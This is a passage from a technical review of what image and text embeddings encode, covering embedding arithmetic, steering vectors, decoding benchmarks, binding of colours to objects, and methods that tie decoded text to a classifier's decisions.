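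On UT Zappos, these sums identified the right attribute for 36.3% of images, compared with 24.1% for CLIP's ordinary text vectors. On MIT-States, they did worse than the text vectors, at 28.1% against 33.0%. The comparison slightly favors the sums, because they drew on thousands of images from the same dataset. Still, both results suggest that averages of image vectors contain usable parts. The weighting in step 3 made only a small difference.

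Berasi and colleagues also used an image generator to turn the sums into pictures. Scaling up the "burnt" part made a pizza look more burnt. Other sums had unintended effects. The "boat" part also carried water, which affected the picture of a boat in a desert, and the "inflated" part favoured round objects. The sum of "tiger" and "horse" produced something close to a zebra. If nearly every photograph of a boat includes water, averaging can't separate the two. Subtracting such a "boat" part from a harbour scene would also remove some of the water. A decoder might then describe the resulting vector correctly, even though the vector doesn't represent the intended edit.

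### How an analogy can succeed without an edit

Consider vectors with three coordinates, for dog, snow and beach. A photograph of a dog in the snow has the vector (1, 0.2, 0), since the dog dominates the picture. Replacing snow with beach gives

$$(1, 0.2, 0) - (0, 0.2, 0) + (0, 0, 0.2) = (1, 0, 0.2).$$

This is exactly the vector of a dog on a beach. But its cosine similarity to the starting vector is $1/1.04 \approx 0.96$. A decoder could correctly write "dog" from the starting vector alone, so only the word "beach" tests whether the arithmetic worked.

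A high similarity to the target is weak evidence for the same reason. The table compares the correct edit with three controls:

| Edit | Cosine with a dog on a beach |
|---|---|
| Snow replaced with beach | 1.00 |
| None | 0.96 |
| Same size, unrelated direction | 0.93 |
| Reversed: more snow, less beach | 0.86 |

Even the reversed edit scores 0.86. Without the controls, that could pass for a success.

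Word analogy tests commonly bar the search from returning any of the input words, which hides the problem. Suppose the arithmetic above left the vector unchanged at (1, 0.2, 0). The nearest picture would be the dog in the snow, but the rule excludes it, along with the snow scene and the beach scene that supplied the other two vectors. The nearest remaining picture is the dog on the beach, so the test counts the edit as a success even though it did nothing.

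Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed that this affects real tests, where the answer is often a close neighbour of the starting word. Linzen proposed simple baselines, such as taking the starting word's nearest neighbour or reversing the sign of the difference. If these do about as well as the proper calculation, the test has measured which words are close together rather than whether the difference is consistent.

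Excluding the inputs from the possible answers can also produce misleading findings. *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2020) examined analogies that researchers had used as evidence of gender bias, such as "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse". The usual software could not return "doctor" because it was one of the inputs. An analogy that rules out the unbiased answer can't show that word vectors are biased, though they may well be.

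Image retrieval is less prone to this fault. Kiros and colleagues took their starting pictures from outside the collection they searched, so the search could not return them. But a large collection contains many other blue cars, and the search would probably have returned those if the edit had no effect. A text decoder has no excluded answers, but a benchmark can make an equivalent mistake by giving credit for words that the decoder also writes for the unedited vector. The ZeroCap benchmark may do this.

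A better score is the cosine between $e - s$ and $t - s$, where $s$ is the starting vector, $e$ is the edited vector and $t$ is the vector of a real example of the target. Subtracting $s$ removes what the start and the target have in common, so the score measures whether the edit moved in the right direction. In the example, it is 1 for the correct edit, 0 for the unrelated direction and −1 for the reversed edit. The test requires a real photograph of the target that otherwise resembles the starting one, which is often hard to find.

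### Does one direction work for every kind of image?

A single successful edit could be luck, so recent tests use many pairs. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 vision encoders on ten changes, such as two to three, clean to dirty and dog to horse. They sorted the images into groups that look quite different from one another. For numbers, the groups were handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and computer-drawn spheres.

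Within each group, they paired images of two with images of three so that the total distance between paired vectors was as small as possible. This should make the pairs differ in little besides the number. Write $\Delta_k$ for the difference between the vectors of pair $k$, and $\hat v_{-k}$ for the average difference over all the other pairs. Their measure of consistency is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos(\Delta_k, \hat v_{-k}).$$

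Pair $k$ is left out of the average so that it isn't compared with itself. The test of whether a direction carries over compared the average difference from one group with the pairs in another. The baseline used differences between randomly chosen images.

Within a group, directions were more consistent than the baseline in 99.1% of 2,530 tests. Between groups, this was true in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests, and the result depended heavily on the change:

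| Change | Tests between groups that beat the baseline |
|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 94.6% |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% |

Directions can beat the baseline without agreeing closely. For one CLIP model, the two-to-three directions agreed across all four groups, but the cosines were only 0.08 to 0.29. A DINOv3 model had a consistent direction within handwritten digits (0.61) and another within raised fingers (0.58), but the two directions showed no detectable agreement. Adding the digit direction to that model's vector for two raised fingers would therefore do little to turn it into a vector for three.

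DINOv3 may still encode the number of fingers in a separate direction. A consistent direction within one group is limited evidence of a concept of number, because it could represent something else, such as the extra skin in the picture when a third finger is raised. Encoders with more consistent directions within groups also tended to have more agreement between groups. Where agreement was high, a direction from one group worked better as a classifier in another.

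Arithmetic can also fail when the relation is present but other information obscures it. Feucht and colleagues tested country–capital analogies on hidden states of the language model Llama-2-7b. With the raw hidden states, the nearest neighbour was right about 50% of the time at best. They then applied a transformation, built from the model's weights, that picks out information about word meaning. Accuracy rose to about the level the model reaches when prompted with the same analogies.

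### Does everything else stay the same?

An edit to an embedding should change the intended attribute and leave the rest alone. Baia and Cavallaro (2025) tested this in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* with OmniBind, a model that embeds several kinds of input in a shared space. When they added a text vector for "wedding" to the vector of an unrelated image, its similarity to "wedding" rose, while its similarity to the concepts already in the image barely changed. Subtracting "baby" from another image also lowered its similarity to "one year old", as it should, and left its similarity to unrelated concepts fairly stable. They show results for individual images but give no average, so it isn't clear how often edits work this well.

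They also tested addition on text alone. Over 1,000 random pairs of concepts, the sum of the two separate vectors had an average cosine of 0.61 with the vector of the two concepts written together (the joint vector). They compare this with an average of 0.35 between synonyms of "car". A more useful baseline would be the cosine between each concept's own vector and the joint vector. If the two separate vectors have equal length, are at right angles and each have a cosine of only 0.43 with the joint vector, their sum has a cosine of $0.43 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.61$ with it.

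Side effects are easier to notice when a model generates whole images and texts. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied three models that generate both. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its output, similar to how Tennenholtz and colleagues shifted film embeddings towards "funny". Zeng and colleagues made each vector by averaging the differences over 100 matched pairs, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", or two edited versions of the same picture. They then added vectors from text while the model was generating images, and vectors from images while it was generating text.

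A language model judged each result against the output without steering, in random order, so the unedited control was part of the test. Zeng and colleagues divided the success of each transferred vector by that of a vector from the same medium as the output. These are some of the averages over models and layers:

| Attribute | Text vector, image output | Image vector, text output |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
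| Red or blue | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Large or small | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

A value above 1 means the transferred vector worked better than the one from images. In two of the models, this was probably because the vectors from images were weak, not because the transfer was especially good.

The vectors' geometry helps explain the transfer. In one model, UniAR, the average happy image was over ten times closer to the average sad image than to the average happy sentence. But the happy-to-sad directions from images and from text had a cosine of 0.47, while random directions stayed within about 0.03 of zero. Images and text therefore occupy separate regions, but the direction from happy to sad is similar in both. This is also why Trager and colleagues could add a difference between image vectors to a text vector. For size, the image and text directions in UniAR were almost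 at right angles, but the text vector still made objects in images larger or smaller, so more than one direction can produce the same visible change.

Some directions changed more than their labels described. A vector for the difference between English and French, taken only from sentences, gave the images mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters, but it also made the people in them look more feminine. A judge asked only whether the images looked more French would have reported a success and missed the change in the people.

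In the interactive article *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, Preston Jensen investigated what such labels leave out. Jensen trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector into a few active features from a large set, on the 384-number vectors of a small DINOv3 model. Two of the resulting directions, out of about 12,000, seemed to mean "strawberry". The first responded at 0.511 to a single large strawberry but only 0.067 to a sliced one. The second responded more as strawberries became smaller or more numerous. Subtracting the first direction would therefore remove something closer to "one large, whole strawberry" than to strawberries in general.

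### Why sums say little about relations

Successful arithmetic is good evidence that some attributes, such as colour or emotion, combine roughly additively in the kinds of images tested. It doesn't show that an encoder represents who did what to whom. If embeddings combined perfectly additively, some relations would be impossible to recover.

Take a photograph of a red car next to a green house, with image vector $x$. If the phrase vectors are exact sums of a colour part and an object part, then

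$$(u_{\text{red car}} + u_{\text{green house}})\cdot x = (u_{\text{green car}} + u_{\text{red house}})\cdot x,$$

because both sides contain the same four parts. CLIP would give the correct pair of phrases the same total score as the swapped pair, whatever the image vector contained. Only the error terms $r_{ij}$ could favour the correct pair. The remainder that a sum-of-parts fit discards is therefore exactly what links each colour to its object.

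Actions have the same problem. The sum of "dog", "chases" and "man" doesn't specify who is chasing. An encoder could preserve the roles by using one vector for a dog that chases and another for a dog being chased, but replacing snow with beach, or blue with red, doesn't test whether an encoder does this. *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023) gives reason to doubt that CLIP does, since it reports that CLIP's text vectors often lose the relations between objects.

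Jensen added two DINOv3 feature directions and adjusted an image's pixels until its DINOv3 vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the sum. Corn kernels plus a triumphal arch gave an arch made of corn, while corn kernels plus screws gave screws lying on corn. Neither sum specifies whether the two things should merge or lie side by side.

No language model was involved, so the combinations can't come from a language prior. But the image-generation procedure has its own biases, and it searches for an image whose vector matches the sum, so a close match is expected. Other arrangements might match just as well. If the vector of a stone arch with corn at its foot were equally close to the sum, the arrangement in a decoder's output of "an arch made of corn" would come from the decoder rather than the sum.

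A direct test of roles could use matched pictures of a dog chasing a cat and a cat chasing a dog. The test would average the change in embedding from the first picture to the second over many such pairs, add it to the embedding of a new picture of a dog chasing a cat, and decode the result. Both animals should appear in the text before and after the edit, so only a change in who chases whom would count. Adding the same average change to a picture of a horse chasing a cow would show whether it represents the roles or just the dog and cat.

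## Which kinds of content survive in a pooled embedding?

A caption covers only a few things in a picture, so it can't show whether the embedding also encodes the number on a player's shirt or the values in a chart. Researchers can find out more by training a decoder to answer questions about the image from its embedding. These tests suggest that pooled embeddings keep the general content of a scene fairly well but lose most written text and many small details. However, some of the apparent loss comes from the decoder, and how much the embedding keeps also depends heavily on how the encoder was trained.

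### Questions about an image the decoder never receives

Li and colleagues released the Generative Embedding Benchmark, a set of 900 questions, in August 2026. A third are about natural images (objects, counts, colours, positions and landmarks), a third about text in scenes, such as signs and handwriting, and a third about documents, such as charts, forms and receipts. They took the questions from existing tests and kept only those that Google's Gemini-3-Flash answered correctly from the image, which should remove most ambiguous or unanswerable questions.

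Each of the seven embedding models tested has its own decoder, trained with the same recipe. An adapter with two linear layers turns the image's vector into one soft token. The language model Qwen3-0.6B takes this token and a question in text, and writes an answer. Training makes one pass through 738,000 conversations about images and updates the adapter and the whole language model, but not the embedding model. The embedding model encodes each image without access to the question, so the same vector has to serve for any question.

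These are the scores in percent, with a model that receives the image itself in the last row:

| Model | Numbers in vector | All questions | Natural images | Text in scenes | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 768 | 28.25 | 58.00 | 13.03 | 13.73 |
| Embed-RL-2B | 2,048 | 29.21 | 55.67 | 20.63 | 11.32 |
| VLM2Vec-V2 | 1,536 | 29.26 | 61.00 | 11.60 | 15.19 |
| SigLIP SO400M | 1,152 | 30.58 | 60.33 | 18.03 | 13.36 |
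| UME-R1-2B | 1,536 | 31.21 | 62.67 | 16.63 | 14.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 2,048 | 32.92 | 61.67 | 23.67 | 13.42 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 4,096 | 33.21 | 62.67 | 23.07 | 13.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (receives the image) | – | 84.30 | 81.67 | 85.60 | 85.63 |

The overall scores are too close to rank the embedding models reliably. The 95% intervals for the lowest and highest scores overlap (25.4–31.2 and 30.2–36.3), and they don't include the variation between training runs, because Li and colleagues trained each decoder only once.

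The differences between kinds of content are much larger. Documents are no harder than other content for a model that receives the image, yet no embedding model scored above 15.19 on them. For one basketball photograph, the decoder answered correctly about the scene and the positions of things in it, but failed on the shirt's lettering, the player's number and the sponsor's name.

Vector length is probably not the main limit on how much detail survives. Kuratov and colleagues fitted over 1,500 tokens of text into one vector by optimizing the vector for that purpose. Embedding models mostly learn to match images with suitable texts, which may only require recording that a picture shows a bar chart about social media, without the value of each bar.

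### About two thirds of the score needs no image

A decoder trained without vectors scored 21.96. The normal decoder scored 32.92 with the right vectors from Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B and 21.13 with another image's vector. So about two thirds of the 32.92 comes from what a language model can guess from the question. The right vector adds 11 points to the text-only score, while the model that receives the image scores 62 points above the text-only decoder. That model also has a larger language model than the decoder, so compression doesn't explain all of the remaining gap.

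Guessing also affects the comparison between categories. Of the 300 questions about natural images, 160 come from MME, a test of yes-or-no questions. Answering those at random would add about 27 points to the category's score. Only 40 of the questions about text in scenes come from MME, so guessing would add about 7 points there, and none of the document questions do. Li and colleagues report the controls for the whole test, not by category, so it isn't clear how far the scores of 62.67 for natural images and 15.19 for documents are above guessing. The embeddings probably hold more information about scenes than about documents, but the gap is likely smaller than the scores suggest.

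### A better decoder finds more

Replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter language model with a 1.7-billion-parameter one raised the score from 34.80 to 36.76 on the 1,800 questions that Li and colleagues set aside for development. The fine-tuning method and the amount of training data mattered far more in the early trial described above, which used a different set of questions. In that trial, going from 200,000 conversations to the full set still raised the score from 48.2 to 57.0, so more data might help further.

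The benchmark's scores, minus what the decoder can guess, are therefore lower limits on what the vectors contain. A low score on documents means that this decoder, with this training, couldn't extract the text.

### Encoding the image together with the question

In a second version of the test, the embedding model receives the question with the image and produces a new vector for each question. All five embedding models built on vision-language models improved, scoring between 44.87 and 65.56. The best, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, scored 81.67 on natural images, the same as the model that receives the image itself, and more than 55 on each of the other two categories.

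The improvement occurs because the model processes the question while it still has access to detailed information from every part of the image. It can select what is relevant, and perhaps even work out the answer, before it compresses everything into one vector. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the embedding model and the decoder different questions about the same picture. When the embedding model was asked about a jersey number and the decoder about a colour, the decoder answered "14". In all four of their examples, the output matched the embedding model's question. Shuffling the embedding model's questions across the whole test lowered the score from 65.56 to 25.60.

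A vector of this kind holds something close to the answer to one question, not a general description of the picture, so it can't be stored for future questions. The score of 65.56 is therefore weak evidence of how much an ordinary image embedding contains.

This version of the test also shows a decoder clearly failing to extract information it received. CLIP and SigLIP can't encode an image and a question together, so their decoders received two soft tokens, one from the image's vector and one from the question's. CLIP's score fell from 28.25 to 4.97, far below that of a decoder given no vector. The decoder still received the same image vector as before and the question as text, so nothing was missing from its input. The extra token or the change in training must have disrupted the decoder.

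A model that does well at search doesn't always produce readable vectors either. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B scored 73.25 on MMEB-V2, second among the five models. That benchmark mainly tests whether an embedding model can pick the right item from a set of candidates. The same model came last in the version of Li and colleagues' test that encodes the question.

### Why small things disappear

Averaging patch tokens weakens anything that occupies only a few patches. Suppose a small object changes colour, which alters $M$ of the $N$ patch tokens by an average of $\overline{\Delta x}$. If the other tokens hardly change, the pooled vector moves by

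$$\Delta z \approx \frac{M}{N}\,\overline{\Delta x}.$$

A decoder can learn to amplify a small change in the embedding, so the change isn't necessarily lost. But recovering it becomes difficult when everything else in the picture varies too.

Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, measured this with a frozen SigLIP encoder that produces 729 patch tokens. Each picture contained one target, 14 pixels wide, among 10 to 50 other shapes on a white background. The target was a circle or a triangle in red, yellow or purple, and small classifiers had to identify which of the six combinations it was. For each test picture, the researchers made edited versions in which the target exchanged its colour or shape with another object, so that the overall numbers of each colour and shape stayed the same.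 A classifier got credit only if it was right about both the original and the edited picture:

| Input to the classifier | Both pictures right |
|---|---|
| Chance | 2.8% |
| SigLIP's own pooled vector | 3.2% |
| Average of the patch tokens | 3.5% |
| Weighted average learned for this task | 93.5% |
| Average of the patches at the target's location | 99.3% |

When the target appeared alone, every method was at least 99.6% accurate, so the pooled vectors could represent a small red circle, but other objects obscured it. To measure this effect, Michalkiewicz and colleagues took how much a vector changes when only the other objects change and divided it by how much the vector changes when the target changes. For the average of the patch tokens, this ratio rose from 7 with 10–19 other objects to 15 with 40 or more. For the learned weighted average, it stayed near 0.3.

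The learned average gave nearly all its weight to relevant patches without being given the target's location, though it had to learn which content was relevant. SigLIP's own pooled vector also comes from attention pooling, but it uses the same query for every purpose and did no better than a plain average.

Results on real photographs were similar but less dramatic. Each pair of questions asked for the colours of two things of the same kind in one picture, such as the upper and lower animal. Classifiers with a pooled vector got both colours right for about 4% of pairs, compared with 2.3% from the question alone. They got 17% when the question determined the weights of the average, and 33% with the patches inside the correct box. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the low maximum partly to noisy labels and objects with several colours. They found the same trends with CLIP and SigLIP 2,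 but didn't report on encoders trained without language.

### Which colour belongs to which object

With fewer and larger objects, pooled vectors can preserve the link between an object and its colour. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* that CLIP keeps this link in both its image and text vectors. A perfectly additive embedding would lose it, as the previous section explained.

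Koishigarina and colleagues used computer-generated scenes with two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped 50% to 56% of the time, about the same as guessing. But a linear classifier trained to name the colour of a particular object from CLIP's image vector was right 95% to 99% of the time, even for combinations that weren't in its training data. A classifier that could detect only which two colours were present would be right about 50% of the time, which is a more useful baseline than the 12% expected from guessing among eight colours. As a check, they trained an encoder to record which features were present without linking them to objects. Classification was 66% accurate with its vectors, compared with 96% with CLIP's on the same scenes.

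Accuracy for image vectors fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, which fits the results on crowded pictures. An easier task was to detect whether a crowd of green spheres and red cubes also contained one red sphere. Linear classifiers did this with over 80% accuracy for up to 35 objects. The other objects in this task are of only two kinds, so there is much less variation to obscure the red sphere.

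CLIP's image and text vectors represent the links between colours and objects differently. The classifiers for image vectors and for text vectors had weights with a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.20. Applying a learned linear map to the text vectors raised accuracy at choosing the right caption to 94–97%. Decoders such as CapDec learn from CLIP's text vectors and then describe its image vectors. They could swap two colours even when the image vector links them correctly, because they learned to find the links in a different direction. An adapter trained on captioned images wouldn't have that problem, but it would still need captions that mention the colours of several objects.

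### Relations, word order and counts in text vectors

Relations are easier to test in text, because the right answer is the original sentence. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang encoded each caption as a single vector and trained the language model T5-large to reconstruct the caption from it. They trained the decoders on the text of Conceptual Captions and tested them on 18,100 short captions with randomly combined nouns, such as "a crab lifting a rhino", so the decoders couldn't just guess a familiar scene.

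The table shows the share of captions recovered word for word from the embeddings of CLIP ViT-L/14 and of Sentence-BERT, an encoder trained only on text. Both encoders produce vectors of 768 numbers.

| Example of caption type | CLIP | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| An orange cat | 81.8% | 91.8% |
| A cat yawning | 71.6% | 78.4% |
| A cat chasing a dog | 37.2% | 48.8% |
| An orange cat and a brown dog | 23.6% | 32.8% |
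| A cat to the left of a dog | 17.8% | 44.8% |
| A cat that is not orange | 10.4% | 32.8% |
| Two cats | 3.0% | 37.3% |

One vector can hold much more than this. When Kamath and colleagues trained a text encoder specifically so that a decoder could rebuild the sentence, the decoder reproduced 92.9% of captions exactly from vectors of 1,024 numbers. That average excludes counts and negations. CLIP's training does less to make the text encoder preserve word order, since few images in a batch would show the same animals with their roles reversed.

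Exact matching understates CLIP's performance in some rows. The decoder often turned a caption such as "three shrimps" into "three of shrimp", which counts as an error although the number is right. It also added details, such as "in a hand" after "a tarantula". The decoder reproduced the caption with two colours only 23.6% of the time, although Koishigarina and colleagues' classifiers could identify colours in CLIP's text vectors almost perfectly. Those classifiers had to choose one colour in simple, repetitive captions, which is far easier than writing an entire unfamiliar sentence.

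Still, the decoder's failures are related to CLIP's failures at matching captions to images. Kamath and colleagues collected pairs of photographs whose captions differ in one word, such as "left" and "right". CLIP chose the right caption for both photographs in 85% of the pairs that differed in an adjective, but in only 8% of the pairs that differed in which of two objects was on the left. Guessing would give 25%. When the decoder got at least one of the two captions wrong, CLIP failed to match the captions to the right photographs 96% of the time. When the decoder got both right, CLIP still failed 59% of the time. A text vector that preserves the caption is therefore not enough for a correct match. The image vector may lack the relation, or may represent it in a way that doesn't match the text.

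### What training with language changes

How an image encoder was trained affects how easily a language model can name what is in an image. Merullo and colleagues compared three encoders, connecting each to the frozen six-billion-parameter language model GPT-J with a linear map. CLIP had been trained with captions, NF-ResNet-50 with category labels, and BEiT on images alone, by predicting hidden parts of them. They also tested a BEiT further trained on category labels. They trained all the linear maps on Conceptual Captions.

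| Encoder | Learned from | CIDEr on COCO | Named the right animal | Correct answers about images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
| BEiT with further training | Images, then labels | 51.0 | – | – |
| NF-ResNet-50 | Labels | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEiT | Images alone | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet-50, untrained | Nothing | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| No image | – | – | – | 37.0% |

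The animal test used 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Captions decoded from BEiT embeddings seldom named the right animal, but the wrong animals they named were on average as closely related to the right ones as those in CLIP's mistakes (both scored 0.80 on a scale where 1 means the same animal). So BEiT's captions conveyed roughly what sort of animal was pictured, but usually not the species.

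The most informative comparison is between the two versions of BEiT, which have the same design and learned from the same images. Training on labels more than doubled the caption score, from 22.3 to 51.0. This training may have added information that distinguishes similar animals, or rearranged existing information so that a linear map could convey it. To find out which, Merullo and colleagues trained classifiers directly on the encoders' outputs. The classifiers generally distinguished objects less well from BEiT's outputs than from those of the other two encoders, but far better than from an untrained network's. On one set of tiny images, they did better with BEiT's outputs than with NF-ResNet-50's. This suggests that BEiT has some of the missing information but not all of it.

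The last column shows that a decoder's answers can be misleading about what an embedding contains. With four worked examples in each case, the language model answered more questions correctly with no image than with BEiT's output. BEiT's output clearly contained information about the image, since captions generated from it were far better than those generated from an untrained network's output. The language model evidently couldn't use that information to answer questions, possibly because the input was unfamiliar.

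Merullo and colleagues didn't use pooled embeddings for every encoder. They used 144 vectors per image from CLIP, 196 from BEiT and two from NF-ResNet-50. The encoders also differ in size and training data, so comparing CLIP with the others is less reliable than comparing the two BEiTs.

A later study, *Data or Language Supervision* (2025), trained a CLIP and a DINO encoder on the same data under otherwise matched conditions and put each into the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5. Across 20 sets of questions, CLIP was 7.5% better at reading text in images, and the two were about equal on most other tasks. Although LLaVA receives separate patch tokens instead of a pooled vector, the result suggests that part of CLIP's usual advantage over DINO comes from its training images, and that training on captions helps most with reading text in images.

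### Learning what words mean from pictures

Models trained without captions can still be exposed to language, because photographs often contain writing. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, to find out whether vision encoders learn the meanings of written words this way.

They printed 1,481 words and names, plus 80 invented words, on the same 96 photographs. In a matching control picture, a scrambled texture replaced the letters. For each word $w$ they computed

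$$\hat\tau_w = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\big[f(x_s \oplus w) - f(x_s \oplus \tilde w_s)\big],$$

where $f$ is the encoder's pooled embedding, $x_s \oplus w$ is photograph $s$ with the word on it, and $x_s \oplus \tilde w_s$ is its control. They then subtracted the average over all the words. The result represents what the word itself contributes, apart from the background and the presence of some kind of lettering.

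In the two largest DINOv3 models, words with related meanings had similar vectors. For 60% of countries, the capital was among the ten words nearest to the country's name, out of 1,560 other words, compared with 55% for a CLIP model and at most 2% for the DINOv2 models. The nearest word to "germany" was "berlin" in the larger DINOv3 models and "meatloaf" in the largest DINOv2. Synonyms were among the ten nearest words much less often, for only 6% and 10% of words in the two DINOv3 models and 20% in CLIP. Language models that received the words as text reached 69–74%.

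In some models, written words also matched pictures of the things they name. Gjølbye and colleagues compared the vectors of 200 printed words, such as "tiger", with the average photograph vector for each of 1,000 ImageNet categories. In DINOv3-H, a model that Meta trained to imitate the largest DINOv3, the right category was among the ten nearest for 64.5% of words. The figure was 32.5% for the largest DINOv3, 85.5% for CLIP and no more than 1% for DINOv2. The average similarity in DINOv3-H barely changed when they used only photographs without detectable text, so labels inside the pictures can't explain the match.

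Gjølbye and colleagues don't know how the models learned this. DINOv3's training images came mainly from public Instagram posts, which could show words next to the things they name or next to related words. Model size alone isn't enough, since other image-only models with at least a billion parameters showed no such effect.

The earlier argument was that a city's name decoded from a DINOv2 vector comes from the adapter or the language model. This may not hold for a large DINOv3 model, because the encoder itself may link a landmark to the written name of its city. But a single embedding may represent such links only faintly. The results above average over 96 pictures per word, and with four pictures DINOv3-H found only about 2% of synonyms. Nobody has yet shown that a text decoder can use these links.

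### Losses between the encoder and the language model

Vision-language models pass the vision encoder's output through an adapter, usually called a connector. Lancaster's vectors come from layers after the connector, so they can lack details present in the encoder's output. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of connectors in LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL.

One test measured how many of an image's nearest neighbours stayed the same after the connector. About half did for LLaVA and Idefics2, but only about 10% did for Qwen2.5-VL. Another test searched for other photographs of the same bird species. After the connector, the share of searches with a correct result in the top five fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2. It rose from 11.7% to 26.4% for Qwen2.5-VL, the model whose neighbours had changed most.

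An embedding's nearest neighbours can change without any information being lost. For example, suppose one image's embedding is at (0, 0) and two others are at (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first of these is closer. Multiplying every first coordinate by 3 moves that one to (3, 0), which makes the second closer. Dividing by 3 restores the original positions, so no information was lost. A connector can rearrange a space in this way and even make it more useful, as seems to have happened in Qwen2.5-VL.

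Their second test addresses this by training a network to rebuild the encoder's patch tokens from the connector's output. LLaVA's captions had a CIDEr score of 87.0 for the quarter of COCO images that were easiest to rebuild and 74.0 for the hardest quarter. The difference was larger in Idefics2 (66.1 and 40.8), but Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship. LLaVA also answered questions less accurately when the patches containing the answer were hard to rebuild. For one photograph, it gave the fifth number as 18 instead of 8, and patches showing that number were among the ten with the largest reconstruction errors.

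Complicated pictures may be harder both to rebuild and to describe, which would produce the same pattern even if the connector lost nothing. Li, Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that a large error could mean their network failed to learn the reconstruction. To find where a detail disappears, one could average the vectors from just before and just after the connector, train the same kind of decoder on each average, and test whether each decoder can recover the detail. If only the decoder trained on the earlier vectors could, the connector would have removed the detail or made it harder to extract. If neither could, the averaging may have hidden the detail, so the next step would be to test the patch tokens.

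## Does the vision model use what the decoder reads out?

A decoder can correctly describe something in a vector that has no effect on the vision model's output. Suppose a classifier distinguishes cows from horses using a vector of three numbers, which measure horns, mane and grass. Its last layer computes two scores:

$$\text{cow} = \text{horns} + 0.2\,\text{grass}, \qquad \text{horse} = \text{mane} + 0.2\,\text{grass}.$$

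For a photograph with the vector (3, 1, 5), the scores are 4 and 2. Without the grass, they would be 3 and 1. The difference is 2 either way, so the classifier gives "cow" the same probability. A text decoder would probably mention the grass, since grass has the largest value in the vector, and this would correctly describe the photograph. But a reader who took the text as an explanation of the decision would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses grass to recognize cows.

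Some classifiers rely on the background, so the text alone can't show whether the model uses what the decoder reads out. Researchers have tried to tie the text more closely to the model's decision, and more recently to edit what the decoder reads and check whether the model's output changes.

### Counting words to find shortcuts

*Learned Visual Features to Textual Explanations* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) introduces TExplain, a method for finding shortcuts, which are cues such as the background that a classifier relies on instead of the object. TExplain uses all 577 tokens (443,136 numbers) from the last layer of a vision transformer. An adapter trained on 14 million captioned images passes them to a frozen BERT language model. For each image, TExplain samples 1,000 sentences of 20 to 30 words and reports the most frequent words. But a word can also be frequent because the language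 model tends to produce it whatever the image shows.

In the first test, Taghanaki and colleagues trained an encoder to distinguish cats from dogs after adding red apples to every training picture of a cat. They then added apples to all the test pictures. "Apple" was among the frequent words for cats but not for dogs, which they take as evidence that TExplain's output reflects what the encoder has learned. The result for dogs is puzzling, because an encoder that treats an apple as a sign of a cat should also respond to an apple next to a dog, and might classify the dog as a cat. They don't report how the encoder classified those pictures.

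On the Background Challenge, a set of ImageNet photographs with altered foregrounds and backgrounds, "water" was the most prominent word for fish, and "tree" and "branch" were prominent for birds. When a piece of background covered the bird in one photograph, the classifier still predicted kinds of bird. This is good evidence that the classifier used the background in that photograph, but it comes from changing the photograph, not from the word counts, which only suggested testing the background.

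The most practical test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. Taghanaki and colleagues selected the 29% of training images whose most frequent word wasn't "bird". They used Grad-CAM to find and mask the region matching that word, then trained the classifier further on the masked images. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 78.0% to 88.2%. Masking a random 29% of the images raised it to 82.3%, so about 4 of the 10 points didn't depend on TExplain. The remaining 6 are uncertain because the accuracies are averages of three runs that varied by about 3 points.

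TExplain also receives information that the classifier can't use. A standard vision transformer computes its class scores from only the final layer's class token. The other 576 tokens in that layer don't affect the prediction, but they make up nearly all of TExplain's input.

### Tying the text to the classifier's weights

A classifier's score for class $c$ is $f \cdot w_c$, where $f$ is the image's vector and $w_c$ is the class's weight vector. In *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2025) treat these weight vectors as translations of the class names. For example, they embed "an image of a goldfish" with a text encoder trained only on text, and train a small network to turn that embedding into the classifier's weight vector for goldfish. ImageNet provides only 1,000 such pairs, so training takes about 10 seconds. The network can then turn any phrase into a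 vector $\hat w$ to compare with $f$.

This links the text to the decision. If a phrase's vector is a weighted sum of class weights, $\hat w = \sum_c a_c w_c$, then

$$f \cdot \hat w = \sum_c a_c\,(f \cdot w_c),$$

which is a weighted sum of the class scores. Content that affects no class score then can't change which phrase fits best. The network's output needn't be exactly such a sum, but training pushes it in that direction.

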